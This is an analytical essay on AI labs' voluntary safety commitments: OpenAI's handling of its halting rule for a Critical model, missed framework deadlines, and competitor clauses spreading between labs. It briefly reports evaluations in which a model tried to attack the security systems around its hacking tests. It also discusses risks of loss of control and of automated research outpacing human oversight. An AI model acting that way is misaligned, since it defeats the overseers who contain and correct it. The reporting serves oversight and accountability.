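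Another possible defence, though a weak one, is that the rule did not apply until OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, the day it published a section headed "Safeguards required for critical capabilities". Under that reading, a company could postpone a halt by postponing its verdict. The reading also conflicts with OpenAI's own practice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May to meet legal requirements, states that the company had treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out.

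The dates also suggest that OpenAI did not fully comply. It never called the 7 August list a Critical standard, and it was still raising its requirements for large training runs later that month. Some Astra training and evaluations continued in the meantime.

On another view, OpenAI partly followed the rule. It held back its largest run and many smaller workloads, but the instruction to "halt further development" has no exception for small or secure runs. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that its limit on development should not prevent "safety-enhancing" work, but version 2 has no such sentence. Much of the work that continued might have counted as safety-enhancing, since OpenAI said it was using smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards. Its accounts don't show how much of the work also made the models more capable.

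A third possibility is that OpenAI reinterpreted the rule while it was in force. The company acted as though work on a Critical model could continue wherever that work met the new controls. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the release, that the framework "requires safeguards even for internal deployment" and that it had paused workloads without them. This fairly summarizes version 2's general requirement for Critical models but leaves out the duty to halt, which OpenAI also did not mention in its posts of 7 August, 18 August or 1 September. OpenAI also did not announce that it was using version 2's competitor clause, although using that clause required an announcement.

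The public record best fits the view that OpenAI reinterpreted its rule, though an internal Critical standard dated early August would be good evidence that it had followed the rule. The new reading may even be better than the old rule, because stopping everything would also have stopped the work needed to test the safeguards. But OpenAI could have amended the framework to permit this, and observers would then have known the rule before the largest run restarted.

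### What OpenAI has written since

The closest thing to a published Critical standard is the section in the 1 September post, which sets two goals for safeguards. They must robustly prevent malicious users from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in critical systems or attack well-defended targets. They must also quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own, during development and after release.

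OpenAI published test results alongside these goals. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cybersecurity requests from people trying to trick it, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another, researchers gave the models very hard hacking exercises and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI did not publish a pass mark, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a refusal rate of 80 percent would have kept development on hold. The published standard for High models is just as vague, so the section might still count as a Critical standard. If so, OpenAI published it four days after restarting the run.

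OpenAI does not appear to have published a new framework by early December, three and a half months after it said it would revise the old one. In 2025 it had taken about two months from announcing a revision to publishing it. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run, and said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". Another post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, described OpenAI's safeguards for research, internal use and release on 18 November.

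The halting rule is still in the current Preparedness Framework, but that document is voluntary. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with the law, defines its highest cybersecurity tier almost the same way as Critical but includes no duty to halt at that tier. OpenAI could therefore remove the rule from its next Preparedness Framework without changing the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

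### The next Critical model

Version 2 applies the same halting rule to two other types of Critical model, those that could help create dangerous new biological weapons and those that could fully automate AI research. The standards for these also appear to be unwritten, so people inside and outside OpenAI will probably look to the Astra case for guidance.

If they conclude that OpenAI followed the rule, the lesson is that a company may hardly have to stop if it writes its standard early, and that outsiders should ask to see the standard well before a model nears the threshold. If they conclude that OpenAI only partly complied, they will expect a slowdown next time and argue about how large it should be.

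A reinterpretation would have wider effects, because it would replace the halt with a rule that managers could apply to any Critical model. That rule might work reasonably well for biology, where the main danger during development is that someone steals or misuses the model, and strict security reduces both risks. It suits automated research less well, because the danger there is that a model improves its successors faster than people can oversee them, which could happen even in a perfectly secure environment. Letting secure workloads continue could mean continuing the activity that the halt should stop.

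The August pauses could also make OpenAI more likely to comply next time. OpenAI said meeting the new security standards had involved "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has now built much of the isolation and monitoring it lacked, so another pause should be less disruptive. Engineers have also seen their leaders hold back an important training run, which gives them a reason to prepare for the next threshold and to object if someone proposes ignoring it.

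Like Anthropic's pause in November, the August pauses are weaker evidence of commitment if an uncommitted company would also have paused. In the earlier example with invented numbers, keeping a promise that requires a sacrifice raises the chance that a lab is committed from 70 to 90 percent. But after a public security breach, even an uncommitted lab has good reason to stop and repair its systems. If an uncommitted lab would pause 60 percent of the time and a committed lab would pause 90 percent of the time, a pause raises the chance from 70 to only 78 percent.

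The delays could also have the opposite effect and make people who remember them more reluctant to declare the next model Critical. Karnofsky described the same pressure at Anthropic. OpenAI's assessors gave Astra the higher rating despite the consequences, which is evidence that they could resist that pressure in this case. It is less clear whether the same people will make the next decision. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and told Constantin that research leaders for each type of risk now report to its head of safety (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

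A pause at the next threshold would be stronger evidence of commitment if no breach had forced OpenAI to repair its systems anyway. OpenAI could provide evidence sooner by publishing Critical standards for biology and automated research now, before it has a model whose release depends on them.

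## What follows when a lab misses its own deadline?

OpenAI's halting rule was hard to judge because the company had never published its standard for ending a halt. Promises with dates are easier to judge. If a company promises a document by 10 May and publishes it on 20 August, the document is 102 days late. How the company handles its next deadline is then some evidence of whether the first miss mattered. However, few safety promises have dates, and most of the well-documented ones that do are Anthropic's.

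### How often companies keep voluntary promises

A missed deadline is easier to interpret when we know roughly how often companies keep voluntary promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the fifteen companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every question, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

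The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed two months later.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give two averages for this commitment, 17 and 22.9 percent, but only the lower one fits their other results. Eleven companies scored zero, and none of the other five met more than two of the three requirements, so the average cannot be above 21 percent.

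These scores measure what companies have shown in public, and only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything, so some companies may have scored zero for work they did but didn't disclose. But companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for watermarking without doing anything. The commitments also applied immediately, so the scores don't measure whether companies meet deadlines. They do suggest that an outsider looking for public proof of a voluntary promise in 2024 would have found it about half the time.

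### Companies that never published a framework

The sixteen original Seoul signatories had a clear deadline for publishing a safety framework, the Paris summit that opened on 10 February 2025.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of frameworks, shows that about a month later ten of the sixteen had published one, counting a draft from xAI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on its own devices. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute had published nothing.

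Several of the companies that did publish left things out. The Midas Project (2025) judged that ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, fell short on at least one part of the promise. It gave six companies an F and its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, summarised the same assessment as six companies in full compliance, four in partial compliance and six that fell short.

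A company can miss a deadline by delivering what it promised late, or by delivering less than it promised, even if it does so on time. A fixed date can encourage a company to publish a thin document on time, because that usually attracts less criticism than publishing nothing. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks against risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Their criteria are stricter than the Seoul text, but a framework that combined the best practices of all twelve companies would have scored 54 percent.

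The four companies with no framework seem to have treated the deadline as lapsed. METR still listed all four as missing a framework in December 2025, and none was among the twelve developers that Zhu counted in September 2026. None appears to have announced a new date. The Seoul commitments had no penalty for missing the deadline, and the visible consequences were mostly bad grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Mistral was still receiving a failing grade in a broader assessment in July 2026.

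### Late, and less than promised

xAI met the Seoul deadline with a draft. In it, xAI (2025) promised an updated version "within three months", which amounted to giving itself an extension. The draft applied only to models not yet in development, and its thresholds were placeholders such as "X% (e.g. 15%)".

The new deadline, 10 May, passed without any acknowledgement from xAI (Wiggers, 2025, *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*). In July, xAI released Grok 4 without the system card that leading labs normally publish with a new model (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). A framework published on time might still not have covered Grok 4 if xAI was already developing the model in February.

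xAI published the finished framework on 20 August, together with its first model card. The framework was late and weaker than the draft. The draft had eleven placeholder thresholds. xAI (2025) kept one, the 50 percent limit on dishonesty, dropped the other ten, and added its limit on restricted biology and chemistry questions. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* called the loss of thresholds the biggest difference between the two documents.

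xAI may have had a good reason to drop some of the draft's example limits. The limit on a test of practical virology was 15 percent, when the best existing model already scored 35 percent. A company that applied this limit to what its models know could not have released a competitive model. But xAI didn't give this or any other reason in the new framework. It wrote that it planned to add more thresholds, but this time it set no deadline, so it could not miss one. By June 2026 it had also removed the only two numerical limits it had.

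xAI was more punctual when the deadline was a legal one. Its next version, dated 30 December 2025, came out two days before California's law on AI transparency took effect, and xAI stated in it that the framework complied with that law. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five companies, including xAI, had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The institute still thought the frameworks had "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-makers. Legal deadlines may therefore do more for punctuality than for quality.

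Google's case is less clear-cut because its promise contained no date. At the White House in 2023, it agreed to publish a report on every major new model, covering safety tests and significant limitations, and critics took this to mean at the time of release. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a report. On 2 April, a spokesperson said that the model had been tested before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but none had appeared a week later, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). The first version came out later in April and was light on detail, according to *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

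Google's later record is mixed. On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems, which then scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the update ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update. If so, users had the model for seven days before its report appeared. That would be a shorter delay than in 2025, but Google also argued that no new report was due, which it had not done in 2025.

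### Anthropic's late tests and dated goals

Anthropic's late evaluations in 2024 were almost the opposite of xAI's late framework. They were three days late, and Anthropic said their standard rose because its staff used the time to improve how they drew out the model's abilities. Anthropic judged that the delay posed minimal risk, and disclosed it in the same announcement in which it doubled the interval between tests.

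The size of that extension is harder to justify than the delay. Anthropic overran by three days, then added about three months to the interval, roughly thirty times the overrun. A grace period of a week or two would have been enough. Avoiding rushed tests is a good reason for a longer interval, but Anthropic did not explain why it doubled the length.

Anthropic was less open about another date. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust was due to appoint three of the company's five directors by November 2024. In May 2025, the journalist Garrison Lovely noticed that the company's website listed only four directors. Anthropic had not answered his question about this when he published his article.

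Since February 2026 Anthropic has set itself many more dates. Most goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap have one, and the company logs every change. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it would try to avoid making goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute". Seven dated goals had closed by 19 October, according to the log and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026):

- Anthropic met two goals early. It finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards 87 days ahead of schedule, and an internal report on data retention three days ahead.
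- It met one on the day, a prototype for checking that a model's answers come from the right set of weights.
- It recorded two as complete just after their target dates, by one day and by seven. The entries say only that the work was complete "by" then, so both may have been on time.
- It postponed one before it was due, a study of how its staff could work under extreme security, and then met the new date.
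- It retired one after the date had passed, a set of measures for keeping Claude's behaviour in line with its published principles, which Anthropic calls a constitution.

Five more goals were still open, with dates between December 2026 and July 2027.

The retired goal was due on 1 October. Eighteen days later, Anthropic reported that it had done much of the work but had tested its arguments about the model's alignment less extensively than it had intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of training data against the constitution, because the checks found nothing that its other reviews had missed. It said it wanted to think more about which alignment goals were most useful. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic changed its mind or failed to carry out its plan. Anthropic has dropped the deadline, but the Roadmap still lists "measures for upholding Claude's Constitution"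 among the things the company expects to have in place when AI can automate top-level research, possibly in early 2027.

### Extensions before and after the deadline

On 5 May, ten days before the security study was due, Anthropic postponed it to 30 September. It said that it was moving the staff to more urgent security improvements and that it doubted isolated networks would be practical within a year or two. By the new deadline, it had built working prototypes, which was more than the inventory and cost estimate it had promised for that stage, but it had done little on physical security.

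A company that announces an extension before the deadline changes the rule without breaking it. People who were relying on the date can object or make other plans, and the company has to choose a new date without knowing for certain whether it can meet it. If the company changes the rule after missing the deadline, it already knows how late it was. It can choose a new limit that would have allowed the delay, as Anthropic's six-month interval would have, which makes the breach look like a fault in the rule.

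Advance notice is also some evidence about the company. In the earlier example with invented numbers, an ordinary exception lowered the chance that a lab was committed from 70 to 37 percent. Suppose that a committed lab about to miss a deadline announces it in advance 80 percent of the time, and an uncommitted lab 40 percent of the time. After an announcement, the chance that the lab is committed is

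(0.7 × 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.112 / 0.208 ≈ 0.54

If the lab misses the deadline without giving notice, the chance is only 16 percent. It misses the same deadline in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from whether it gave notice.

A company could exploit this by repeatedly postponing a goal without technically missing a date. Delays are therefore worth measuring from the first date as well as the latest one. Measured from the first date, the security study was 138 days late, and xAI's finished framework, first due at the Paris summit, was 191 days late.

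### What happened to the next deadline

| Promise | Date promised | Date met | Explanation | Next deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks from four Seoul signatories | 10 February 2025 | Not met by December 2025 | None known | No new date |
| xAI's final framework | 10 May 2025 | 20 August 2025 | None known | More thresholds promised, with no date |
| Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | At release, in late March 2025 | Later in April 2025 | Report was "forthcoming" | Disputed for Deep Think, on time for Gemini 3.1 Pro |
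| Anthropic's 2024 evaluations | Every three months | Three days late | Extra time improved the tests | Interval doubled to six months |
| Anthropic's policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | By 8 July 2026 | None | Two new goals with dates |
| Anthropic's security study | 15 May 2026 | 30 September 2026 | Staff needed for more urgent security work | New date met |
| Anthropic's constitution goal | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired | Rethinking its alignment goals | No new date |

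In four of the seven cases, the company set a looser deadline next or none at all. Missing one date may have made the next easier to relax, or the companies may have learned that their original dates were unrealistic. Seven cases, four of them from one company, are too few to tell these explanations apart.

The clearest difference is between companies that explained their delays and those that did not. The four Seoul signatories and xAI gave no public reason and set no further date for the missing work. Anthropic usually gave a reason and kept setting dates, though it retired one goal. Explaining a delay may make a company more careful about the next deadline, since people will be watching for it. But a company that takes its deadlines seriously is probably also more likely to explain a delay, so the explanation may not have caused the better record.

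Anthropic's deadlines for two new policy goals will add a little evidence. It has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support independent evaluators inside AI companies, and another by 15 January 2027 on managing the pace of AI development. It can meet the second deadline, but not the first, by explaining why it decided not to publish a proposal.

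## Do exceptions at one lab lead to exceptions at others?

A company's exception could also affect its rivals, who may copy it or feel freer to make exceptions of their own. The competitor clause is a good test of this because several companies adopted one within a few months. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six companies had some version of it by October 2025.

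### How the clause spread

Anthropic's original clause, from September 2023, applied only in an "extreme emergency". Version 2.0, in October 2024, extended it to cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, and so posed a serious risk. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

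Google DeepMind's first framework had no such clause. In the second, published on 4 February 2025, the company wrote that its adoption of the whole framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar protocols. It deleted that sentence in September 2025 but kept narrower comparisons with rivals.

Meta published its first framework the same month and put the comparison into the threshold itself. Meta counted a model as critical only if a catastrophic attack "would not occur without this particular model". If a rival had already released an equally dangerous model, Meta's might never reach the threshold, so Meta would not need an exception. Microsoft and Amazon also published frameworks that February in which they compared their models with existing tools.

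OpenAI followed in April 2025 with the strictest conditions. It must "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, and then meet several further requirements, including staying more protective than that developer.

| Framework | What must be true of rivals | What else the clause requires |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 (September 2023) | One is about to cause a global catastrophe | Consulting governments |
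| Anthropic 2.0 (October 2024) | One has passed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledging the overall risk and pressing for regulation |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 (February 2025) | They have not adopted similar protocols | Nothing specific |
| Meta 1 (February 2025) | Another model already makes the attack possible | Nothing, because the comparison is part of the threshold |
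| OpenAI 2 (April 2025) | One has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | No meaningful increase in overall risk, a public announcement, stronger safeguards than the rival's, and evidence of this |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 (April 2026) | A similar public model has weaker safeguards | An internal decision that the remaining risk is acceptable |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in February 2026, reversed the clause. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker ones, and promises stronger ones only if its rivals have them or it has a clear lead. Anthropic put these promises in an appendix and warned there that it would often lack the information to tell whether they applied.

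Google DeepMind's current clause is looser than OpenAI's. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets Google DeepMind judge its security adequate if, for example, it matches the security of similar models. If every company applied that test, they could all pass with weak security. OpenAI's clause prevents this by requiring the company to stay more protective than the careless developer, although the difference could be slight.

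### Does matching a careless rival add little risk?

The case for these clauses is that strong safeguards on one model achieve little if criminals can use another model that lacks them. A company that relies on this argument has to show that a rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not add much to the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. Anthropic could not determine whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and rivals keep many of their safeguards secret.

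The argument can fail even with perfect information. A terrorist may not know which model is the most dangerous, or may find it hard to switch to that model. Two models with different strengths may also be more useful together than either alone. Harm from accidents, such as bad medical advice, grows with the number of people using unsafe models.

The argument is weakest for models that might escape human control. Williams and colleagues give an example in which one model has a 1 percent chance of causing a loss of control, and a second similar model could double the risk. If ten companies each released such a model and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one loss of control would be nearly 10 percent, though each company could say it had added only 1 percent. Google DeepMind's framework partly reflects this difference. It lists rivals' safeguards as a consideration in deciding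 whether to release a model that criminals could misuse, but not in deciding whether to release one that could automate AI research.

No company appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause. For OpenAI, this is evidence that it hasn't used its clause, because it has to announce any use. Google DeepMind compares itself with rivals as part of its ordinary risk assessments, and its framework doesn't require it to announce those comparisons, so it could rely on a rival's weak safeguards without outsiders finding out.

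### Four companies and their pause commitments

The broadest evidence that companies have moved in the same direction comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators collected by the institute up to 3 June. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. Some of the four had made their commitments depend on what competitors did.

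This finding is a judgement by experts who read the frameworks, and the index does not measure how far each company moved. The detailed section attributes the claim that the retreat has "undermined safety frameworks across the board" to one reviewer, who was writing about Anthropic, but the summary attributes it to "reviewers", which makes it sound more widely shared. The panel still gave Anthropic's framework the highest grade of the nine, a B-.

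The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risks and wants the index to create "reputational pressure" on companies. Axios pointed out that several panel members share the institute's concerns. The only company reply Axios published was from Mistral, which objected that the method penalises developers who release their models' weights. All four companies with weakened pause commitments had answered the institute's survey, but Axios reported no response from them to this finding.

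The same condition about rivals has spread to newer proposals for a pause. According to the index, Anthropic and OpenAI, within days of each other in 2026, endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three made this conditional on several well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone could verify, and none offered to pause first.

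### Influence or shared pressure?

Companies that face the same pressure will tend to weaken their commitments at about the same time even if they ignore each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that competition is intense in half of all years. In those years each of two labs has a 60 percent chance of weakening a commitment, and in the other years each has a 10 percent chance. Overall, the second lab weakens a commitment in 35 percent of years. In years when the first lab does so, the figure is

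(0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.35 = 0.185 / 0.35 ≈ 53 percent

Neither lab has influenced the other. The second lab's figure is higher only because the first lab mostly weakens its commitments in years of intense competition. To show influence, a researcher would have to find that the second lab is more likely to weaken a commitment after the first has done so, when competition is equally intense.

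The labs shared a lot of pressure. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (March 2026) described growing competition between companies and between the United States and China, and international summits that had turned from safety towards commerce. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that all the labs "succumb to the incentives". He also blamed the labs for those incentives, because he thinks the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

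The dates are consistent with some influence. Google DeepMind and Meta added their clauses about four months after Anthropic broadened its own, and OpenAI added its clause exactly six months after. But the Paris summit was the deadline for publishing a framework, which explains why so many companies wrote or revised theirs in February 2025. The deadline does not explain why they included similar conditions, though several companies worried about falling behind competitors could have thought of them independently.

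Anthropic's version 3.0, which dropped its pause commitment, cannot have caused the changes at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, because both came earlier. OpenAI loosened its framework ten months before version 3.0, and Google DeepMind made its own framework conditional two months before OpenAI's change. Those changes may have influenced Anthropic, which justified version 3.0 by what it expected less careful developers to do, but it did not cite an exception by any particular company.

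Companies borrow from each other's frameworks and sometimes acknowledge it. In footnotes to version 2 of its framework, OpenAI credited Anthropic for the idea of separate reports on capabilities and safeguards, and wrote that Meta's framework had partly informed its five criteria for deciding which risks to track. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework because it did not meet those criteria.

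This is the clearest documented link between one company's framework and a weaker commitment at another, though it is not quite a case of one exception leading to another. Meta broke no promise by choosing narrow criteria for its first framework, and OpenAI might have dropped persuasion without Meta's example. The case does suggest that a company can lower a rival's standards by publishing a less demanding framework. OpenAI gave no source for its competitor clause, which resembles Anthropic's but adds conditions that Anthropic's lacked. If OpenAI did borrow the clause, it made it stricter.

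### What rivals did after version 3.0

Williams and Freund warned that other companies might use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return. Many of these companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so an admission by Anthropic that its promises were unrealistic could influence them. Williams and Freund also hoped that rivals would copy the new Risk Reports and public goals.

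Meta's revision came within about two months and partly supports both predictions. Meta dropped its rule against releasing high-risk models but promised a report with each major release. Meta said in its announcement that the reports would cover "where our evaluations fell short". Anthropic had also given up a firm prohibition while promising more openness. But California and the European Union had begun to require similar reports, so Meta had a reason to write them regardless of what Anthropic did.

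Meta also moved away from comparing its models with rivals' models. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* classes a model as high-risk if it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic attack, even if other models could do the same. For most cyberattacks, Meta now compares the cost or time an attack takes with what would be feasible without advanced AI, so a rival's careless release no longer raises the risk threshold. The old test of whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack remains in only one part of the critical threshold. If version 3.0 had simply encouraged other labs to rely on their competitors' behaviour, Meta should have made more use of these comparisons.

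Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision of its safety framework gives little support to the warning. The company raised the security it recommends for models that criminals could misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced groups. It also began to track some less severe risks at lower levels of capability. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the update an overall improvement but called its new governance section thin.

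xAI is the closest match, since it removed its last numerical limits in June 2026. But it had dropped most of its draft thresholds the previous August, long before version 3.0, and European rules may explain the later cuts. None of the three companies appears to have cited Anthropic's decision as a reason for its own.

OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is also evidence against the idea that exceptions simply spread from one lab to another. On 14 August Anthropic argued in a 186-page report that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Four days later OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its own training, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* described. However, OpenAI had just had a serious security failure, which gave it reasons to pause that Anthropic's example was unlikely to outweigh.

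Together, these cases make it unlikely that version 3.0 led labs in general to weaken their commitments. They do not rule out a smaller effect, such as making it easier for a manager at another company to win support for a looser rule. Evidence of that would be in internal emails and minutes, where managers would have less reason to hide that they were following a competitor.

### Can good practices spread the same way?

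Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long argued that companies can also improve each other's behaviour, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". Other developers can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. If responsible practices attract talented staff and customers, rivals have a commercial reason to adopt similar practices.

Amodei says that when someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He also says the effect is strongest when the most responsible company is also the leading one, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

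This account comes from a chief executive defending his company's strategy, and he does not name the practices that spread this way. Other evidence suggests the pressure from staff is real. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it had not paused work in August. Customers may matter too. After Anthropic refused in early 2026 to let the American military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts. But OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks within hours of the Defense Department cutting its use of Claude.

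Under version 3.0, Anthropic will also make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's new safeguard if it is much better than Anthropic's own and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost. This competitor clause can only raise standards, though Anthropic does not promise to delay a model until it has caught up. Williams and Freund encouraged other companies to copy the clause.

A more recent test of the argument is the use of embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. They can examine models before release and see how the company uses them internally. In autumn 2026, Amodei proposed that all leading companies have embedded evaluators, and committed Anthropic to having them whatever its rivals did. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given this access to six people from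 METR. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

About a month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, more organisations than Anthropic had brought in. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

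Amodei's argument predicts this sequence, which is at least as suggestive as the spread of competitor clauses but has the same weakness as evidence. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence had urged the whole industry to take similar steps, so both companies may have been responding to the government. They had also faced the same criticism in the July index, that outsiders rarely examined how companies used their models internally. The index quoted OpenAI's disclosure that outside testing had finished only "after some period of broad internal use". Four agreements probably took more than a month to negotiate, so OpenAI may have begun before Anthropic's October announcement. METR was involved at both companies, so evaluators may also carry practices from one company to the next.

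The evidence for Amodei's view would be stronger if companies less exposed to political pressure adopted embedded evaluators after losing recruits to Anthropic or OpenAI. Embedded evaluators are also relatively easy for rivals to match, because a company can admit them and still release its models on schedule. Anthropic's decision on 30 November to hold back new models is a harder test of his view, because any rival that follows it will have to give up sales.

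## How do observers judge a lab after it breaks or changes a promise?

When a lab makes an exception to a commitment, its staff, regulators, investors and customers have to decide how far to rely on its next promise. Psychologists and political scientists have measured how people react to broken or changed promises in experiments with small sums of money and imaginary wars, but none of these experiments involved an AI company. The evidence about AI companies comes from a public statement, resignations, commentary and a share price. This evidence is more directly relevant but much harder to interpret.

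### False promises in a trust game

In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) had 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22, play seven rounds of a game with an unseen partner. In each round the participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to the partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner then chose how much to give back. The researchers had decided in advance that the partner would return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five. Participants learned the partner's choice in every round, even if they had kept their money.

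Participants' experiences differed only in the messages they received. Before each of the first two rounds, half of them received a written promise that the partner would return $12, but the partner did not do so either time. Before the third round, some received a new promise that the partner would return $9 every time, some received an apology, some received both and some received neither.

A broken promise did surprisingly little to reduce participants' trust in the next one. In round 2, participants who had just seen their partner break a promise and then received another were still 35 percentage points more likely to pass their money than those who had received no promise. In round 3, without a new message, both groups trusted the partner about equally little. Once the partner started behaving well, participants who had received false promises were slower to trust again, and by round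 6 they were 36 percentage points less likely to pass their money than those who had received none. Under the researchers' model, participants in a longer game would eventually pass their money about 89 percent of the time to a partner who had made no false promises and 52 percent to one who had, though the margin of error on that gap is wide.

The new promise raised passing in round 3 by 58 points among participants who had not received false promises, but by only 7 points among those who had. It had no measurable long-run effect in either group, since by then participants could judge the partner's conduct for themselves. The apology alone had no measurable effect, though it included neither an explanation nor compensation.

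If people judge labs this way, a company that promised more could end up with a worse reputation than one that promised less and behaved identically. A company that drops a commitment and announces new ones, as Anthropic did with its Roadmap, may get little credit for the new ones until it has kept several. Trust in a lab would probably recover more slowly than in the game, because outsiders see only some of what a lab does.

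Schweitzer and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that a second betrayal after a period of good behaviour might do far more harm than the first. This would be a precedent effect on expectations.

### Leaders who go back on their word

Political scientists use the term "audience costs" for the support a leader loses at home by making a threat and then backing down. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, measured them with experiments inside opinion surveys. Respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In some versions the American president stayed out from the start, and in others he threatened to send troops and then did not. The empty threat reduced approval by 16 percentage points, and the penalty was larger when the president escalated further before backing down. When respondents explained their disapproval, 72 percent objected that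 the president had said one thing and done another.

Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, ran a similar survey of 2,226 people recruited online in 2014. They added the opposite case, in which the president promises to stay out of the war and then sends troops. Some respondents also read that the president had changed course because of new information about American interests, and that military experts agreed with the decision.

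| What the president said | What the president did | Reason given | Respondents who approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | – | 51% |
| Would send troops | Stayed out | None | 29% |
| Would send troops | Stayed out | New information | 65% |
| Would send troops | Sent troops | – | 53% |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | None | 41% |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | New information | 51% |

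Backing down from a threat without a reason reduced the president's approval by 22 points, compared with staying out all along. With a reason, his approval was 14 points higher than if he had never made the threat. Breaking a promise to stay out reduced approval by 12 points without a reason, and by a statistically insignificant 2 points with one.

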